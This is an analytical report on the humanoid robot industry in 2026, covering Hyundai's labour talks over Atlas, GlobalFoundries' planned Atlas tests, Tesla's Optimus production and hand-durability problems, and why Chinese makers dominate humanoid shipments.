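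The union began partial strikes on 13 July, the same week Hyundai confirmed the SoftBank purchase. By 21 August it had held 15 strikes totalling 60 hours per worker, as 최 (2026) reports in *현대차 노사, 올해 임협 타결…성과급 400%+1270만원*. The last was an eight-hour walkout, the union's first full-day strike in ten years. Because the plants run two shifts, production lines stopped for about 120 hours.

Lee (2026), in *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production*, puts lost sales at more than 1 trillion won ($723.5 million), while the Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026) cites industry sources who put them above 2.3 trillion won, with 55,200 vehicles not built. The higher estimate looks more plausible because it works out to about $30,000 a vehicle.

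Robots were only one issue in the strike. Lee calls new technology one of the key issues that delayed a deal, but 최 does not mention it among the main points of conflict, which were pay, bonuses, the retirement age and the reinstatement of dismissed workers. Atlas gave the union a new reason to worry about job security, but the talks would have been difficult anyway.

#### How the talks ended

The two sides reached a tentative agreement on 25 August, 111 days after their first meeting, and union members approved it on 31 August. Of the 31,166 who voted, 61.55 percent were in favour, according to Herald Economy's *현대차 노사, 올해 임협 최종 타결…찬성 62%로 잠정합의안 가결* (2026). Those in favour made up slightly less than half of the union's 39,638 members, because about a fifth did not vote.

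Most of the agreement concerned money. Workers received a rise of 100,000 won ($72) a month in basic pay, a bonus of 400 percent plus 12.7 million won, and 15 Hyundai shares each. The company also agreed to drop ten claims for damages against the union. The two sides put off a dispute about regular bonuses until the 2027 talks (최, 2026, *현대차, 임협 111일만에 잠정합의⋯성과금 400%+1270만원*).

The union got less than it had asked for on robots. Hyundai promised to share information about new technology and to work with employees on the changes it would bring. In return, the union accepted that physical AI and robotics were essential to the company's future. The terms that Herald Economy lists include neither a fixed salary nor a right to veto robots.

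Hyundai also agreed to hire 500 technical workers for its South Korean plants, 200 in the second half of 2027 and 300 in 2028. *로봇 공장 만든다면서 생산직 500명 채용···현대차 노사 묘한 타협* (권 and 황, 2026) presents this as a trade in which automation goes ahead and the hiring eases fears of job cuts. But the new workers will equal only 1.3 percent of the union's membership, and retirements could easily outnumber them. Robots may not be the only reason for the hiring. *현대차·기아, 임단협 잠정합의* (홍, 2026) mentions it alongside the rebuilding of one of Hyundai's South Korean plants, which will require the company to move many employees to other jobs.

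Kia's union asked for a special body to protect workers' rights in the age of AI. Kia's tentative deal, reached on the same day as Hyundai's, included a separate agreement to respond jointly to changes in the industry and work towards job security. As 홍 describes it, the agreement sets a shared goal but does not guarantee a specific number of jobs.

Carscoops suggested that South Korean unions might be the main obstacle to using Atlas widely. They are unlikely to stop the first robots, because Hyundai plans to use those in Georgia, where the South Korean union does not represent the workers. They will have more influence when Hyundai wants to bring Atlas to its South Korean plants. The August agreement did not settle whether Hyundai needs the union's consent to do that, and the two sides will meet again in 2027, before the first robots are due to start work.

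### GlobalFoundries: tests in chip plants from 2027

On 17 November 2026 Boston Dynamics announced an agreement with GlobalFoundries, an American company that makes chips for other firms. The companies will start testing Atlas at GlobalFoundries' plants in early 2027. Kommersant's *Человекоподобных роботов Atlas впервые испытают на заводах по выпуску чипов* (2026) calls the chipmaker the first company from outside the car industry to join the Atlas early-access programme.

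Some headlines went further than the agreement. The Korea Daily's *Boston Dynamics Atlas* (2026) said the robot had been "Deployed to Semiconductor Factory", and its photo caption said testing was under way, but the article said testing would start early next year. The Korea Herald's *Boston Dynamics to deploy robots at GlobalFoundries' chip plants* (2026) was correct but easy to misread as being about Atlas, when it referred to the four-legged Spot. Evertiq's *GlobalFoundries to test Atlas humanoid robots in its fabs* (2026) distinguished between the two robots.

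Spot has already spent more than four years patrolling GlobalFoundries' plant in Vermont, where it reads gauges and measures the temperature of pumps and motors. Since April 2026 two more Spots have worked in Singapore, among the supporting equipment beneath the production floor. They have travelled about 900 km, completed 99 percent of their missions and made more than 90,000 inspections, or roughly 200 per robot per day. GlobalFoundries now plans to use Spot more widely at its sites in the United States, Germany and Singapore.

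Boston Dynamics has yet to publish figures like these for Atlas. These figures don't predict how well the humanoid will do, because Spot mostly looks at equipment, while Atlas would have to handle it. But they help explain why GlobalFoundries was willing to try a second robot from the same supplier.

The agreement also fits Boston Dynamics' promise in January to add customers beyond Hyundai and Google DeepMind in early 2027. It is some evidence of outside interest in Atlas, though a test is a much smaller commitment than a purchase. The companies have not disclosed how many robots will take part or what work the robots will do, according to ifeng's *波士顿动力人形机器人首次进入半导体制造领域，Atlas明年在格罗方德工厂测试* (2026).

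Engineers will first look for suitable jobs and then train Atlas to do some of them. A chip plant is a difficult place to start because dust can ruin the chips and there is often little room to move around the equipment and pipes. 최 (2026), in *자동차 공장 밖으로 나온 아틀라스…글로벌파운드리 반도체 팹 투입*, expects the tests to focus on whether Atlas can move and work reliably in those conditions. According to Kommersant, the engineers will also work out what the plants would need to change. Many changes would undermine one of the main reasons for buying a humanoid.

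## How far has Tesla got with Optimus?

By early December 2026, Tesla was building Optimus robots in California but had not delivered any to outside customers. Elon Musk expects those deliveries to begin around the end of 2027. He kept to that date at Tesla's shareholder meeting on 3 December, saying that a useful Optimus made at scale should arrive around the fourth quarter of 2027, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026). Tesla stayed away from CES and has rarely shown the robot at work since, so most of the evidence comes from its investor reports, Musk's remarks and the press.

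### What is Tesla making now?

Tesla stopped making the Model S and Model X cars at its Fremont factory in May 2026 to make room for Optimus. In its second-quarter report, Tesla promised to start producing robots there later in the year, and in its third-quarter report, on 21 October, it announced that production had started. *特斯拉透露Optimus时间表* (胡, 2026) quotes the passage in which Tesla calls these its first production-quality robots and says it has proved that its manufacturing process suits a commercial product, although it will keep changing both the hardware and the process.

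EconoTimes' *Tesla Starts Optimus Production Without Giving an Output Target* (2026) notes that Tesla labels Optimus production an "Early Ramp" and gives neither a production rate nor an annual capacity. Tesla has not published orders or revenue for Optimus either.

The best available estimate of output comes from The Information, a technology news site, as summarised in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026). The site reported that Tesla made a few dozen robots a week in the second quarter and several hundred a week in August, and that managers wanted a line capable of more than 1,000 a week by the end of the year. Tesla had not yet announced production on the high-volume line in August, so it presumably built many of that month's robots with less automation.

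Several hundred robots a week is a lot for this industry. At 400 a week, Tesla would make about 20,000 a year. But few Optimus robots are doing productive work. Lambert writes that Tesla uses most of them for testing, training and collecting data. Those in its factories perform specific programmed tasks in supervised areas. Optimus has also guided visitors around Tesla's engineering headquarters in Palo Alto, which requires walking and talking but little use of the hands.

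Before it goes on sale, the version of Optimus that Tesla plans to sell must meet stricter standards for durability and reliability than the current robots, known as V3. "Production quality" therefore describes how Tesla builds V3 more than whether a customer could rely on it.

### Tesla's case for making robots like cars

Tesla's main argument is that it can design and make nearly everything itself. It develops its own motors, computer chips and AI, and it already runs large car factories. 凤凰网's *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026) reports that Tesla also makes almost all the production equipment for Optimus. Doing this work in-house should make design changes easier, because Tesla's engineers can change a motor, its gears and its software together. It also lets Tesla work around the lack of a supply chain for humanoid parts.

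The next chip, AI5, should go into Optimus around April 2027. Musk says its raw computing power is about ten times that of the current AI4. A faster chip would let the robot run a larger AI model without reacting more slowly. The schedule is tight, because the chip is due to enter production in the second quarter of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says* (2026).

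Tesla designed the Fremont line to make a million robots a year, or about one every 30 seconds, day and night. Owens (2026) reports in *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* that the company has installed the "vast majority" of the line, but that Musk expects to need "a year, maybe longer" to reach full speed. A million a year is 33 times the capacity of Hyundai's planned robot factory and 20 times the 50,000 humanoids that Counterpoint Research expects all makers combined to ship in 2026.

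The number is less strange for a carmaker. Tesla delivered 486,500 cars in the third quarter alone, so the line would produce about half as many robots as Tesla sells cars. But the car market existed long before Tesla did, and nobody yet knows how many customers want a humanoid.

Tesla has also started building a second robot factory in Austin, Texas, with a long-term target of 10 million robots a year. Musk thinks humanoids could eventually provide about 80 percent of Tesla's revenue, which is currently around $112 billion a year. If Tesla's other businesses kept bringing in that much, Optimus would need about $450 billion a year in revenue to reach that share. At $30,000 a robot, that means selling 15 million a year, more than the two factories combined could make at full capacity.

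The price in that calculation is a guess, but Tesla says the cost of making Optimus is approaching the expected cost of its Cybercab, a two-seat driverless car that sells from $29,990. That would make Optimus much cheaper than the $130,000 Atlas. But to keep the cost low, Tesla would have to make Optimus in high volume, which requires a design that no longer changes.

Tesla still faces the usual problems of making a new product, despite its experience building cars. Optimus has about 10,000 parts, according to *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026), and production can go only as fast as the supply of the scarcest part allows. If each part had a one in 10,000 chance of being late or faulty, about 63 percent of robots would have at least one such part. The Information reported misaligned parts on the assembly line and suppliers who could not maintain quality at volume, both common problems at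 this stage.

Musk has become more careful about the schedule. When he was asked, before production began, when it would start, he said he needed to "inject some reality into the situation", as Wayt reports in *Elon Musk Strikes Unusually Cautious Tone on Tesla Call*. On the October call, he said Tesla still had to solve problems with the electromechanical design (above all the hands), wear, and the AI. He expects to have solved them around the end of 2027, so he gives the same date for outside deliveries.

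### Why are the hands so difficult?

Musk said in 2025 that the hand and forearm were harder to develop, electrically and mechanically, than the rest of the robot. Part of the difficulty is the number of joints. In 2024 Tesla showed a hand with 22 degrees of freedom, twice as many as its predecessor, according to *테슬라 로봇 손, 시계 조립하고 산딸기도 살며시* (박, 2026). By comparison, the entire Atlas robot has 56 degrees of freedom.

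If each of the hand's 22 movements had its own motor, a pair of hands would need 44 motors and at least as many sets of gears, and a million robots would need 44 million motors for their hands alone. Designers can reduce the number by having one motor bend two joints, as a person's fingertip usually bends along with the joint below it. Tesla has not disclosed the specification of its latest hand.

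A motor small enough to fit inside a finger is too weak to hold a heavy tool. Tesla therefore puts the motors in the forearm and connects them to the fingers with cords, much as muscles in a human forearm pull on tendons. This keeps the fingers slim and light. However, the cords stretch and rub, and bending the wrist can change how tightly they pull. The software has to account for all of this to calculate where a fingertip is.

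Small motors also spin fast and produce little turning force. Gears trade speed for force, but in a hand they must be tiny and still carry large loads. Tesla had to design custom gears, and one of its engineers said on the October call that their reliability was still a concern. As gear teeth wear, the joint loosens. One degree of looseness at the base of an eight-centimetre finger moves the fingertip by 1.4 mm, enough to miss the hole for a small screw.

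#### Fingers that are both soft and durable

The finger's surface also involves a trade-off between grip and durability. A hard fingertip touches a curved object at only a few points, so it must press harder to grip and may crush a raspberry or let a bolt slip. A soft fingertip flattens against the object and spreads the force. But soft rubber tears and wears away sooner, especially on metal edges, and any touch sensors beneath it get squeezed with every grip. Human skin also tears and wears, but it grows back. Musk told shareholders in December that "the robot does not have self-repair".

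In October Musk said Tesla had to make sure Optimus would not wear out after a month of use. A robot that gripped one part every ten seconds for two eight-hour shifts would close its hand 5,760 times a day, or about 120,000 times in a month of working days.

Frequent replacement could ruin the economics of an otherwise cheap robot. 박 cites an estimate by the research firm TrendForce that hands will make up 20 to 30 percent of a humanoid's hardware cost in the long run. On a $30,000 robot, that is $6,000 to $9,000 for the pair. Over 4,000 working hours a year, the cost would depend mainly on how long they lasted:

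| Life of the hands | Replacement cost a year | Cost per working hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $72,000–108,000 | $18–27 |
| 6 months | $12,000–18,000 | $3–4.50 |
| 2 years | $3,000–4,500 | $0.75–1.13 |

If the hands lasted only a month, the owner would spend more on replacing them each year than on buying the robot. Hands that lasted two years would cost about a dollar an hour, which most factories could accept. Durability therefore matters to a customer at least as much as dexterity.

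#### XPeng and Boston Dynamics face the same problem

In *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, Lambert (2026) writes that XPeng and Boston Dynamics are struggling with the same problems as Tesla. XPeng, a Chinese carmaker, is developing a humanoid called Iron. Its chief executive, He Xiaopeng, said in late 2025 that robot hands used to tighten screws in its factory lasted only about a month. XPeng chose to start with easier jobs, such as guiding visitors and customers.

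Boston Dynamics has simplified Atlas's hands by giving them fewer fingers than a person's. This leaves fewer motors, gears and cables that can fail, and the hands can still sort car parts. But their soft surfaces still have to grip hard objects thousands of times a day, and Atlas will need finer movements when Hyundai moves it from sorting to assembly in 2030. Tesla has chosen a more humanlike hand from the start. If it works, Optimus should be able to use more of the tools people use, but Tesla has to solve the harder mechanical problem before it can sell the robot.

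Optimus's hands have held Tesla back for at least a year. *特斯拉 (TSLA) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿* (2025), a transcript of the October 2025 earnings call, lists the hand and the supply chain as the main obstacles to mass production. According to 易, most of the robot's other electromechanical design has since stabilized, but the hand design has not.

### What is the Optimus Academy?

Optimus still cannot do a wide range of tasks without specific programming, so better hands alone would not be enough. Musk said in October that Tesla was still working through problems with the structure of its AI. Part of the difficulty is a shortage of data. To collect more, Tesla proposes an Optimus Academy, in which 10,000 to 20,000 robots would practise tasks and record what happened.

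Tesla could collect driving data from its customers' journeys because its cars were useful without self-driving software, and millions of people bought them. An Optimus without good software is of little use to anyone, so Tesla must build the robots, keep them and pay for their training before it has customers.

Musk said that Tesla could get the training data only by making "a lot of Optimi" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Musk says training Tesla’s Optimus robots is like raising a toddler*). The training starts with data from people. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software team, has described three sources: factory employees doing their jobs, specialist teams demonstrating tasks, and internet videos. Business Insider reported in October that trainers at Fremont wore helmets with cameras.

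The robots would then practise by what Tesla calls self-play, a form of reinforcement learning. In principle, a robot learning to put a part in a slot would go through these steps:

1. It attempts the task, using what the AI has learned from human data.
2. Software scores the attempt, for example by checking whether the part is fully in the slot.
3. Training makes the movements that led to good scores more likely.
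4. The robot tries again, with the part in a different position.
5. Tesla copies the improved model to the other robots, so that each benefits from the practice of all.

Tesla plans to do this both in simulation and with real robots. Real robots provide details that a simulator misses, such as how a worn finger grips.

Ten thousand robots would record 10,000 hours of practice data for every hour they ran. In less than two and a half hours, they would exceed the 23,500 hours of teleoperated data used in the first stage of training Nvidia's GR00T 2. An hour of a robot fumbling with a box is less useful for training than an hour of skilled demonstration, but it does include mistakes and recoveries.

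Scoring the robots' attempts may limit practice more than the number of robots does. A camera can easily check whether a part is in a slot, but a rule for whether a shirt is neatly folded or a bolt is tight enough is harder to write. Somebody also has to put the objects back after each attempt, unless the robots alternate between opposite tasks such as packing and unpacking a box. The robots also need varied practice, which is hard to provide in one building.

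Tesla can probably afford the robots. At $30,000 each, 10,000 to 20,000 robots would cost $300 million to $600 million, though the early ones surely cost more. The company spent $2.76 billion on research and development in the third quarter. But its quarterly net income fell 43 percent from a year earlier to $787 million, and Musk has told investors not to expect large Optimus sales in 2027.

Time is a tighter constraint for Tesla than money. Building the 10,000 to 20,000 robots it needs would take 25 to 50 weeks at 400 a week, or 10 to 20 weeks at 1,000 a week. Tesla also needs reasonably durable hands to train the AI, even before it needs them for customers. If hands lasted a month, an academy of 10,000 robots would wear out more than 650 of them every day.

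### Has Tesla met its earlier targets?

Musk has given dates for Optimus since the project began. In July 2024, he wrote that Tesla would "hopefully" be in high production for other companies in 2026. Tesla then planned to make 5,000 robots in 2025 and 50,000 in 2026. In October 2025, longportapp.cn reported that Musk had abandoned the 2025 goal, mainly because of problems with the robot's hand. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, he said Tesla would probably be selling humanoids to the public by the end of 2027.

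| Target | Date set | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| High production for other companies in 2026 | July 2024 | Missed; first outside deliveries expected around the end of 2027 |
| 5,000 robots in 2025 | By early 2025 | Reportedly dropped during the year |
| 50,000 robots in 2026 | By early 2025 | Out of reach at the reported rates |
| Start mass production by the end of 2026 | October 2025 | Early production under way, far below the planned rate |
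| Sales to the public by the end of 2027 | January 2026 | Not yet due; Tesla now plans to supply industrial companies first |

Tesla cannot come close to the 50,000 target for 2026. Even if it had made 1,000 robots a week from September through December, it would have added about 17,000 to the few thousand it had probably built before then.

Tesla met its October 2025 target of starting the production line by the end of 2026, although starting a line is much easier than running it at full capacity. Its missed targets were mostly for how many robots it would make and when other people could buy them. The late-2027 delivery date is a target of the second kind, and meeting it also depends on Tesla solving three engineering problems on time. It seems plausible that Tesla will deliver a few robots to a friendly industrial customer by then, but much less plausible that it will be making 20,000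 a week.

Tesla has also changed its planned customers. It now intends to start with dangerous, repetitive or round-the-clock industrial jobs and move into homes as production grows. This order is sensible because a factory can supervise the robot and keep spare hands nearby, but it brings Tesla closer to Boston Dynamics' strategy for Atlas.

### Has the promised video appeared?

On the October call, Musk promised a video within a month or two that would show Optimus doing tasks nobody had programmed in advance. He complained that many humanoid demonstrations look impressive but consist of fixed routines that would fail in the real world. That is a fair criticism of much of what companies showed at CES, and it also applies to Optimus until Tesla publishes a better demonstration.

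The video had not appeared by early December. On 19 November, *特斯拉人形机器人或迎新进展！* (宋, 2026) reported that Musk was again promising a realistic demonstration, this time within two months. That moved the latest date from about 21 December to mid-January 2027.

Groktimus, which Musk presented at the start of December, is easy to confuse with Optimus. It combines Tesla's vision technology with Grok, the AI model from his company SpaceX. *머스크, 게임하는 AI '그록티머스' 라이브 공개* (함, 2026) describes it playing games by controlling a computer in real time. Musk's companies present this as a step towards general control of Optimus. Games, like a robot's work, require fast decisions from moving images, but they don't test whether the software can grip objects, keep its balance or cope with a worn gear.

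On 5 December Tesla's British branch published a film of an Optimus hand fitting parts into a watch, adding a card to a house of cards and picking up a raspberry without crushing it. The film advertised an exhibition at Battersea Power Station in London, and 박 takes it to be a concept video. It doesn't establish that a robot did all this on its own, which would be among the most impressive displays of dexterity so far. A house of cards is also a poor test of whether the same hand could sort metal parts for two shifts a day.

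## Why do Chinese companies ship most of the world's humanoids?

Companies shipped more than 16,000 humanoids worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, and five Chinese makers supplied 85 percent of them, according to figures the research firm Counterpoint published on 3 December. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *China's humanoid robot makers explained* (2026) lists the five as AgiBot with 28.8 percent, Unitree with 26.1, UBTech with 19.8, Booster Robotics with 5.3 and Galbot with 5.0. Shipments for the first nine months of the year passed 38,000, according to 东方财富网's *今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026).

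Chinese companies ship most of the world's humanoids mainly because they sell small, inexpensive robots to laboratories, entertainers and training centres, which can already use a humanoid that isn't ready for factory work. Local parts suppliers and government support help them build these robots cheaply and quickly, and most of their customers are in China. Tesla has so far kept its robots for its own use, and Boston Dynamics has promised its 2026 output to its owner and a research partner.

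### How many humanoids have companies shipped?

The research firm Omdia estimated that about 13,000 humanoids shipped in total in 2025. TechNode reports that AgiBot shipped 5,168 of them, Unitree 4,200 and UBTech 1,000. The six largest makers in Omdia's estimate were all Chinese, according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026). Eurasia Magazine's *Chinese firms lead global humanoid robot production in 2025* puts Tesla, Figure and Agility Robotics at 150 to 500 robots each, or between 1 and 4 percent of Omdia's total.

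Other firms reported higher totals. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* (2026) put Tesla's share at nearly 5 percent, or about 800 robots. The research firm IDC counted around 18,000 shipments, according to CGTN's *China leads the global humanoid robot rise in 2025* (2026).

The estimates for the first half of 2026 are even further apart:

| Who counted | Robots shipped | AgiBot | Unitree |
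|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 | 8,400 | 5,900 |
| Counterpoint | Over 22,000 | 9,700 | Over 7,000 |
| IDC | Nearly 25,000 | Over 8,600 | About 5,000 |
| Chinese industry alliance | Over 30,000, from Chinese makers alone | Not given | Not given |
| Frost & Sullivan | 36,000 | Not given | Not given |

The published percentages for China's lead also measure different things. Smart Analytics Global's figure of more than 97 percent covers all Chinese makers, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026). The 86 percent in Counterpoint Research's half-year report (2026) covers only the five largest makers, all Chinese. Smaller Chinese companies will have made some of the other 14 percent.

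Sources also disagree about what IDC's figure of 77.9 percent measures. TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) presents it as the share that China shipped. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*, says Chinese customers bought about 78 percent of the robots and Chinese companies made 95 percent. His version makes more sense, because exports could explain the gap between the two figures.

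### Why do the totals differ so much?

The main reason is probably the size of the robots. There is no agreed minimum height for a humanoid, and a count that includes classroom and toy robots will be much larger. Even for AgiBot, the market leader, IDC counted only 1,300 full-size robots out of 5,200 in 2025.

UBTech is the most extreme case. The consultancy Frost & Sullivan credits it with more than 16,120 robots and 620 million yuan of revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese Firms Dominate Global Humanoid Robot Revenue Ranking, Frost & Sullivan Says*. UBTech's own half-year report lists 921 full-size humanoids, which brought in 590.3 million yuan. If the two revenue figures are comparable, the other 15,200 robots brought in only about 30 million yuan, or less than $300 each. They are almost certainly small educational machines or toys. Without them, Frost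 & Sullivan's world total would fall from 36,000 to about 21,000, which is between the Smart Analytics and Counterpoint estimates.

The totals also depend on whether a research firm counts robots on wheels. Counterpoint ranked Galbot, which is known for two-armed machines on wheeled bases, third in the first half of the year with over 1,100 robots. A firm that counted only legged robots would exclude most of those, along with AgiBot's G2 factory robots.

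Small makers are also hard to track. IDC counted fewer robots from AgiBot and Unitree than Counterpoint did, but its total is higher because it counted about 11,400 from other makers, compared with Counterpoint's 5,300. China has more than 140 humanoid makers, so one research firm can easily include dozens that another has missed.

Analysts rely heavily on the larger makers' own figures. Unitree's total for 2025 is 4,200 in Omdia's early estimate, 5,215 in the company's share prospectus and over 5,500 in Xinhua's *IPO, athletic feats and mass deployment show China's robot momentum* (2026). The prospectus figure is for robots sold, whereas Xinhua's is for robots shipped, which could include robots that Unitree lent out for demonstrations.

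The biggest problem in comparing Tesla with its rivals is how to count **in-house robots**, the ones a company keeps for itself. Tesla had no outside customers in 2025, so it must have kept the robots that Omdia and Counterpoint included in their totals. In the third quarter of 2026, Tesla was missing from Counterpoint's top five, although The Information reported that it was making several hundred robots a week in August. At 400 a week, Tesla would have matched Galbot's total for the quarter in two weeks. Counterpoint may have left out robots that Tesla kept, or may have estimated its output to be lower.

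China's lead doesn't depend on that choice. Even if Tesla had made 400 robots every week of the quarter and Counterpoint had counted none of them, adding those 5,200 would leave the five Chinese makers with 64 percent of the total. But Tesla would rank first, ahead of AgiBot with about 4,600.

### Parts from nearby suppliers

A humanoid needs dozens of motors, sensors and reducers (the gear sets in its joints). China already makes such parts in large numbers for cars, drones and industrial robots. Morgan Stanley estimates that using more locally made parts has helped make Chinese humanoids at least 20 percent cheaper than foreign ones on average (reported in Chan, 2026, *Chinese humanoid robots dominate the market with thousands shipped a year*). These savings may come largely from actuators, which probably make up most of a humanoid's material cost.

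Unitree designs and makes many of its own parts, including motors, reducers, controllers and lidar, the laser sensors that measure distance. Counterpoint Research credits these parts with giving Unitree's robots good movement at a relatively low cost. The company had also sold four-legged robots for years before its humanoids took off, so it had experience with cheap, powerful leg joints. Tesla also makes parts in-house, but Unitree had a robot business to pay for the work.

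### How cheap are the robots?

Unitree launched the G1 in 2024 at about $16,000 and now lists it from $13,500. Its cheapest humanoid, the R1 Air, starts at $4,900, and the full-sized H2 costs $29,900, all before tax and shipping. Atlas costs $130,000, more than nine times the G1's list price.

The G1 and Atlas are very different machines, though. The G1 is only about 1.3 metres tall, which makes it cheaper to build. Enlarging it to 1.8 metres with the same proportions would make it about 2.7 times as heavy, because weight rises with the cube of height. Its limbs would also be longer, so its joints would need roughly 3.7 times as much turning force to hold the same pose. Stronger joints need larger motors, tougher gears and a bigger battery. A small robot's weaker joints also limit what it can lift, which hardly matters for dancing but rules out many factory jobs.

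Few customers pay the lowest advertised price. Unitree's humanoids sold for an average of about 166,400 yuan ($24,600) in 2025, partly because versions that researchers can program cost more. The average across all makers fell from around $37,000 to just under $30,000 in the year to mid-2026, according to Koetsier. However, IDC's figures for all of 2025, $440 million for 18,000 robots, work out to about $24,000 each. The average therefore depends a good deal on which robots sell in a given period, and these figures don't show that prices are falling steadily.

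Lower prices have opened the market to universities and event companies, but much less to employers who want to replace workers. Chan reports that the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), a German think tank, found that Chinese humanoids are cheaper than others but still "far too expensive for widespread deployment".

### What does the Chinese state contribute?

China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 lists embodied AI, meaning AI that controls robots and other machines, among the industries of the future. It also calls for ways to increase funding for these industries and share the risks of investing in them. Xinhua says embodied AI first appeared in the government's annual work report in 2025. China's local governments, state banks and state-owned companies take their priorities from such documents.

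The state also helps create demand. Morgan Stanley counted more than 2 billion yuan ($295 million) of humanoid orders in China in 2025, many of them from state-owned enterprises that wanted robots for power plants, data centres and entertainment. Estimates of global humanoid revenue that year range from $440 million to a little over $500 million. Some of the orders will have been for later delivery, but state-owned companies were clearly important customers.

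Early orders can help a young industry, because makers learn from each batch and suppliers invest in larger production lines. But a state-owned company may buy a robot to support national policy, without expecting it to save money. Such an order shows that the maker can deliver a robot, but not that other customers would find it worth the price.

State support explains only part of China's lead. Unitree makes a profit, and its foreign customers buy robots without instruction from Beijing. In 2025, the government itself warned of a possible bubble, as the country had over 140 humanoid makers and 330 models but few established uses for the robots.

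### Short design cycles

AgiBot began in February 2023 and launched its first robot, the A1, that August. By the end of 2025 it had three product lines and had made 5,000 robots. It released new versions of two models in April 2026 and reached a total of 20,000 robots that September. Boston Dynamics introduced its electric Atlas in April 2024, showed a static model of the product version 21 months later, and does not expect to supply customers beyond its first two until 2027.

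Nearby suppliers can speed up this work. Suppose a joint needs five revisions, each with a new set of gears. The engineers would wait five weeks if each set took one week to arrive, but about seven months if each took six weeks. A company that builds thousands of robots also finds faults sooner and can correct them in the next batch. The three largest Chinese makers all run their own factories, according to Counterpoint Research's *Chinese Enterprises Leading Global Commercialization Wave of Humanoid Robots* (2026).

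AgiBot looks better than it should in a comparison with Atlas because its customers need less from a robot. A half-size robot that dances at a shopping centre can go on sale with weak hands and a short battery life, whereas Atlas has to lift 30 kg repeatedly and work for years in a car plant. AgiBot's early start in easier markets gave it revenue and manufacturing experience, but we can't infer from its pace there how quickly it could develop a robot to replace Atlas.

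### Who buys the robots, and for what?

Counterpoint Research divides the shipments of the first half of 2026 as follows:

| Use | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment, data collection and research | Over 60% | AgiBot's X2, which companies rent for shows |
| Service and guidance | About 19% | Galbot's robots in unstaffed pharmacies |
| Manufacturing | 13% | AgiBot's G2 on electronics and car-parts lines |
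| Warehousing and logistics | 5% | Sorting and moving goods |

**Researchers** buy robots to experiment on. Unitree's G1 suits them because it is affordable and many other laboratories have one, so they can share software and compare results. A robot that falls over can still be useful to a university, since the project may be to study why it falls.

**Data-collection centres** buy humanoids that people operate remotely to record demonstrations for training robots. This demand depends on the expectation that the data will make later robots useful. If robots could learn mainly from video of people, as Nvidia's recent results suggest, the centres might need fewer humanoids. AgiBot sells robots for this purpose and runs its own data factory.

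**Entertainment companies** often rent humanoids. Renting suits a hotel or shopping centre that wants a robot for one weekend and has nobody who can repair it. AgiBot has invested in a rental platform, which makes the shipment figures harder to interpret because a robot can count as shipped when the platform receives it, even if it then spends most of its time in storage.

Reception and retail work grew quickly in the third quarter. DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026) names shops, theme parks and public places as the main sources of growth. The theme-park operator Chimelong expects to have about 1,000 AgiBot robots by the end of the year. Galbot says it has robots in about 200 stores across nearly 50 Chinese cities.

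#### How many go to factories?

Estimates of how many humanoids do industrial work vary. Counterpoint's shares for manufacturing and logistics come to about 4,000 robots in the first half of 2026. Frost & Sullivan counted only 1,200 in "production operations", about 3 percent of its total. Those robots brought in $78 million, or 14 percent of revenue, because they cost about $65,000 each, while the others averaged $13,000.

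Smart Analytics Global, by contrast, reports that more than 70 percent of shipments went to "industrial and commercial" uses, but commercial uses include greeting visitors at a theme park. Counterpoint's figures for service, manufacturing and logistics add up to only 37 percent, so Smart Analytics probably also counted much of what Counterpoint calls entertainment. The 70 percent figure is therefore poor evidence that factories have become the main customers.

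IDC sees a shift towards practical work. Laboratories, classrooms, exhibition stages and government data centres took about 69 percent of shipments in the first half of 2026, down from 83.8 percent a year earlier. UBTech, which depends most on factories, has signed up customers such as Airbus, but it said in January that its latest factory robot was at most half as efficient as a person, according to MERICS's *UBTech*.

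### Which makers earn the most?

Frost & Sullivan ranks UBTech first by humanoid revenue in 2025 and the first half of 2026, followed by AgiBot, Unitree, Galbot and Leju. These five Chinese companies earned more than half of the world's humanoid revenue over that period. But Counterpoint's ranking for 2025 puts AgiBot first, with over $140 million, followed by Unitree and UBTech.

The top three companies were close in humanoid revenue in 2025. Frost & Sullivan puts UBTech's at 870 million yuan ($130 million). Unitree's prospectus implies 868 million yuan, based on 5,215 humanoids at an average price of 166,400 yuan. AgiBot's revenue was 1.05 billion yuan, but that is for the whole company and may include data and services.

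UBTech's lead in the first half of 2026 is harder to accept. AgiBot's revenue for those six months was close to 2 billion yuan, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). If UBTech ranked first with 620 million yuan, less than a third of AgiBot's revenue came from humanoids. That would be under $10,000 for each of the 9,700 robots AgiBot shipped, which seems too little for a range that includes full-sized and factory models. Either Frost & Sullivan used a narrow definition of humanoid revenue or AgiBot's total includes a lot of other business.

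#### Unitree

Unitree has the best evidence of a working business. On 19 August 2026 it became the first humanoid maker to list in mainland China, when its shares began trading in Shanghai, and it now has to publish regular accounts. In the first nine months of the year, its revenue rose 56 percent to 1.817 billion yuan and its net profit almost quadrupled to 387 million yuan, a net margin of about 21 percent.

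Humanoids provided just over 51 percent of Unitree's revenue in 2025, overtaking four-legged robots for the first time, according to I-Connect007's *China’s Humanoid Robot Output to Up 94% in 2026*. Unitree's accounts show that a company can sell research robots and robot dogs at a profit. They are weaker evidence that a company can profitably sell robots for factory work, since Unitree's customers mostly do their own programming.

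Investors have struggled to value the company. Its shares were priced at 150.80 yuan for the listing and opened at 1,100. They fell to 405.1 in mid-October, then recovered to 745.7 by 1 December, nearly five times the listing price.

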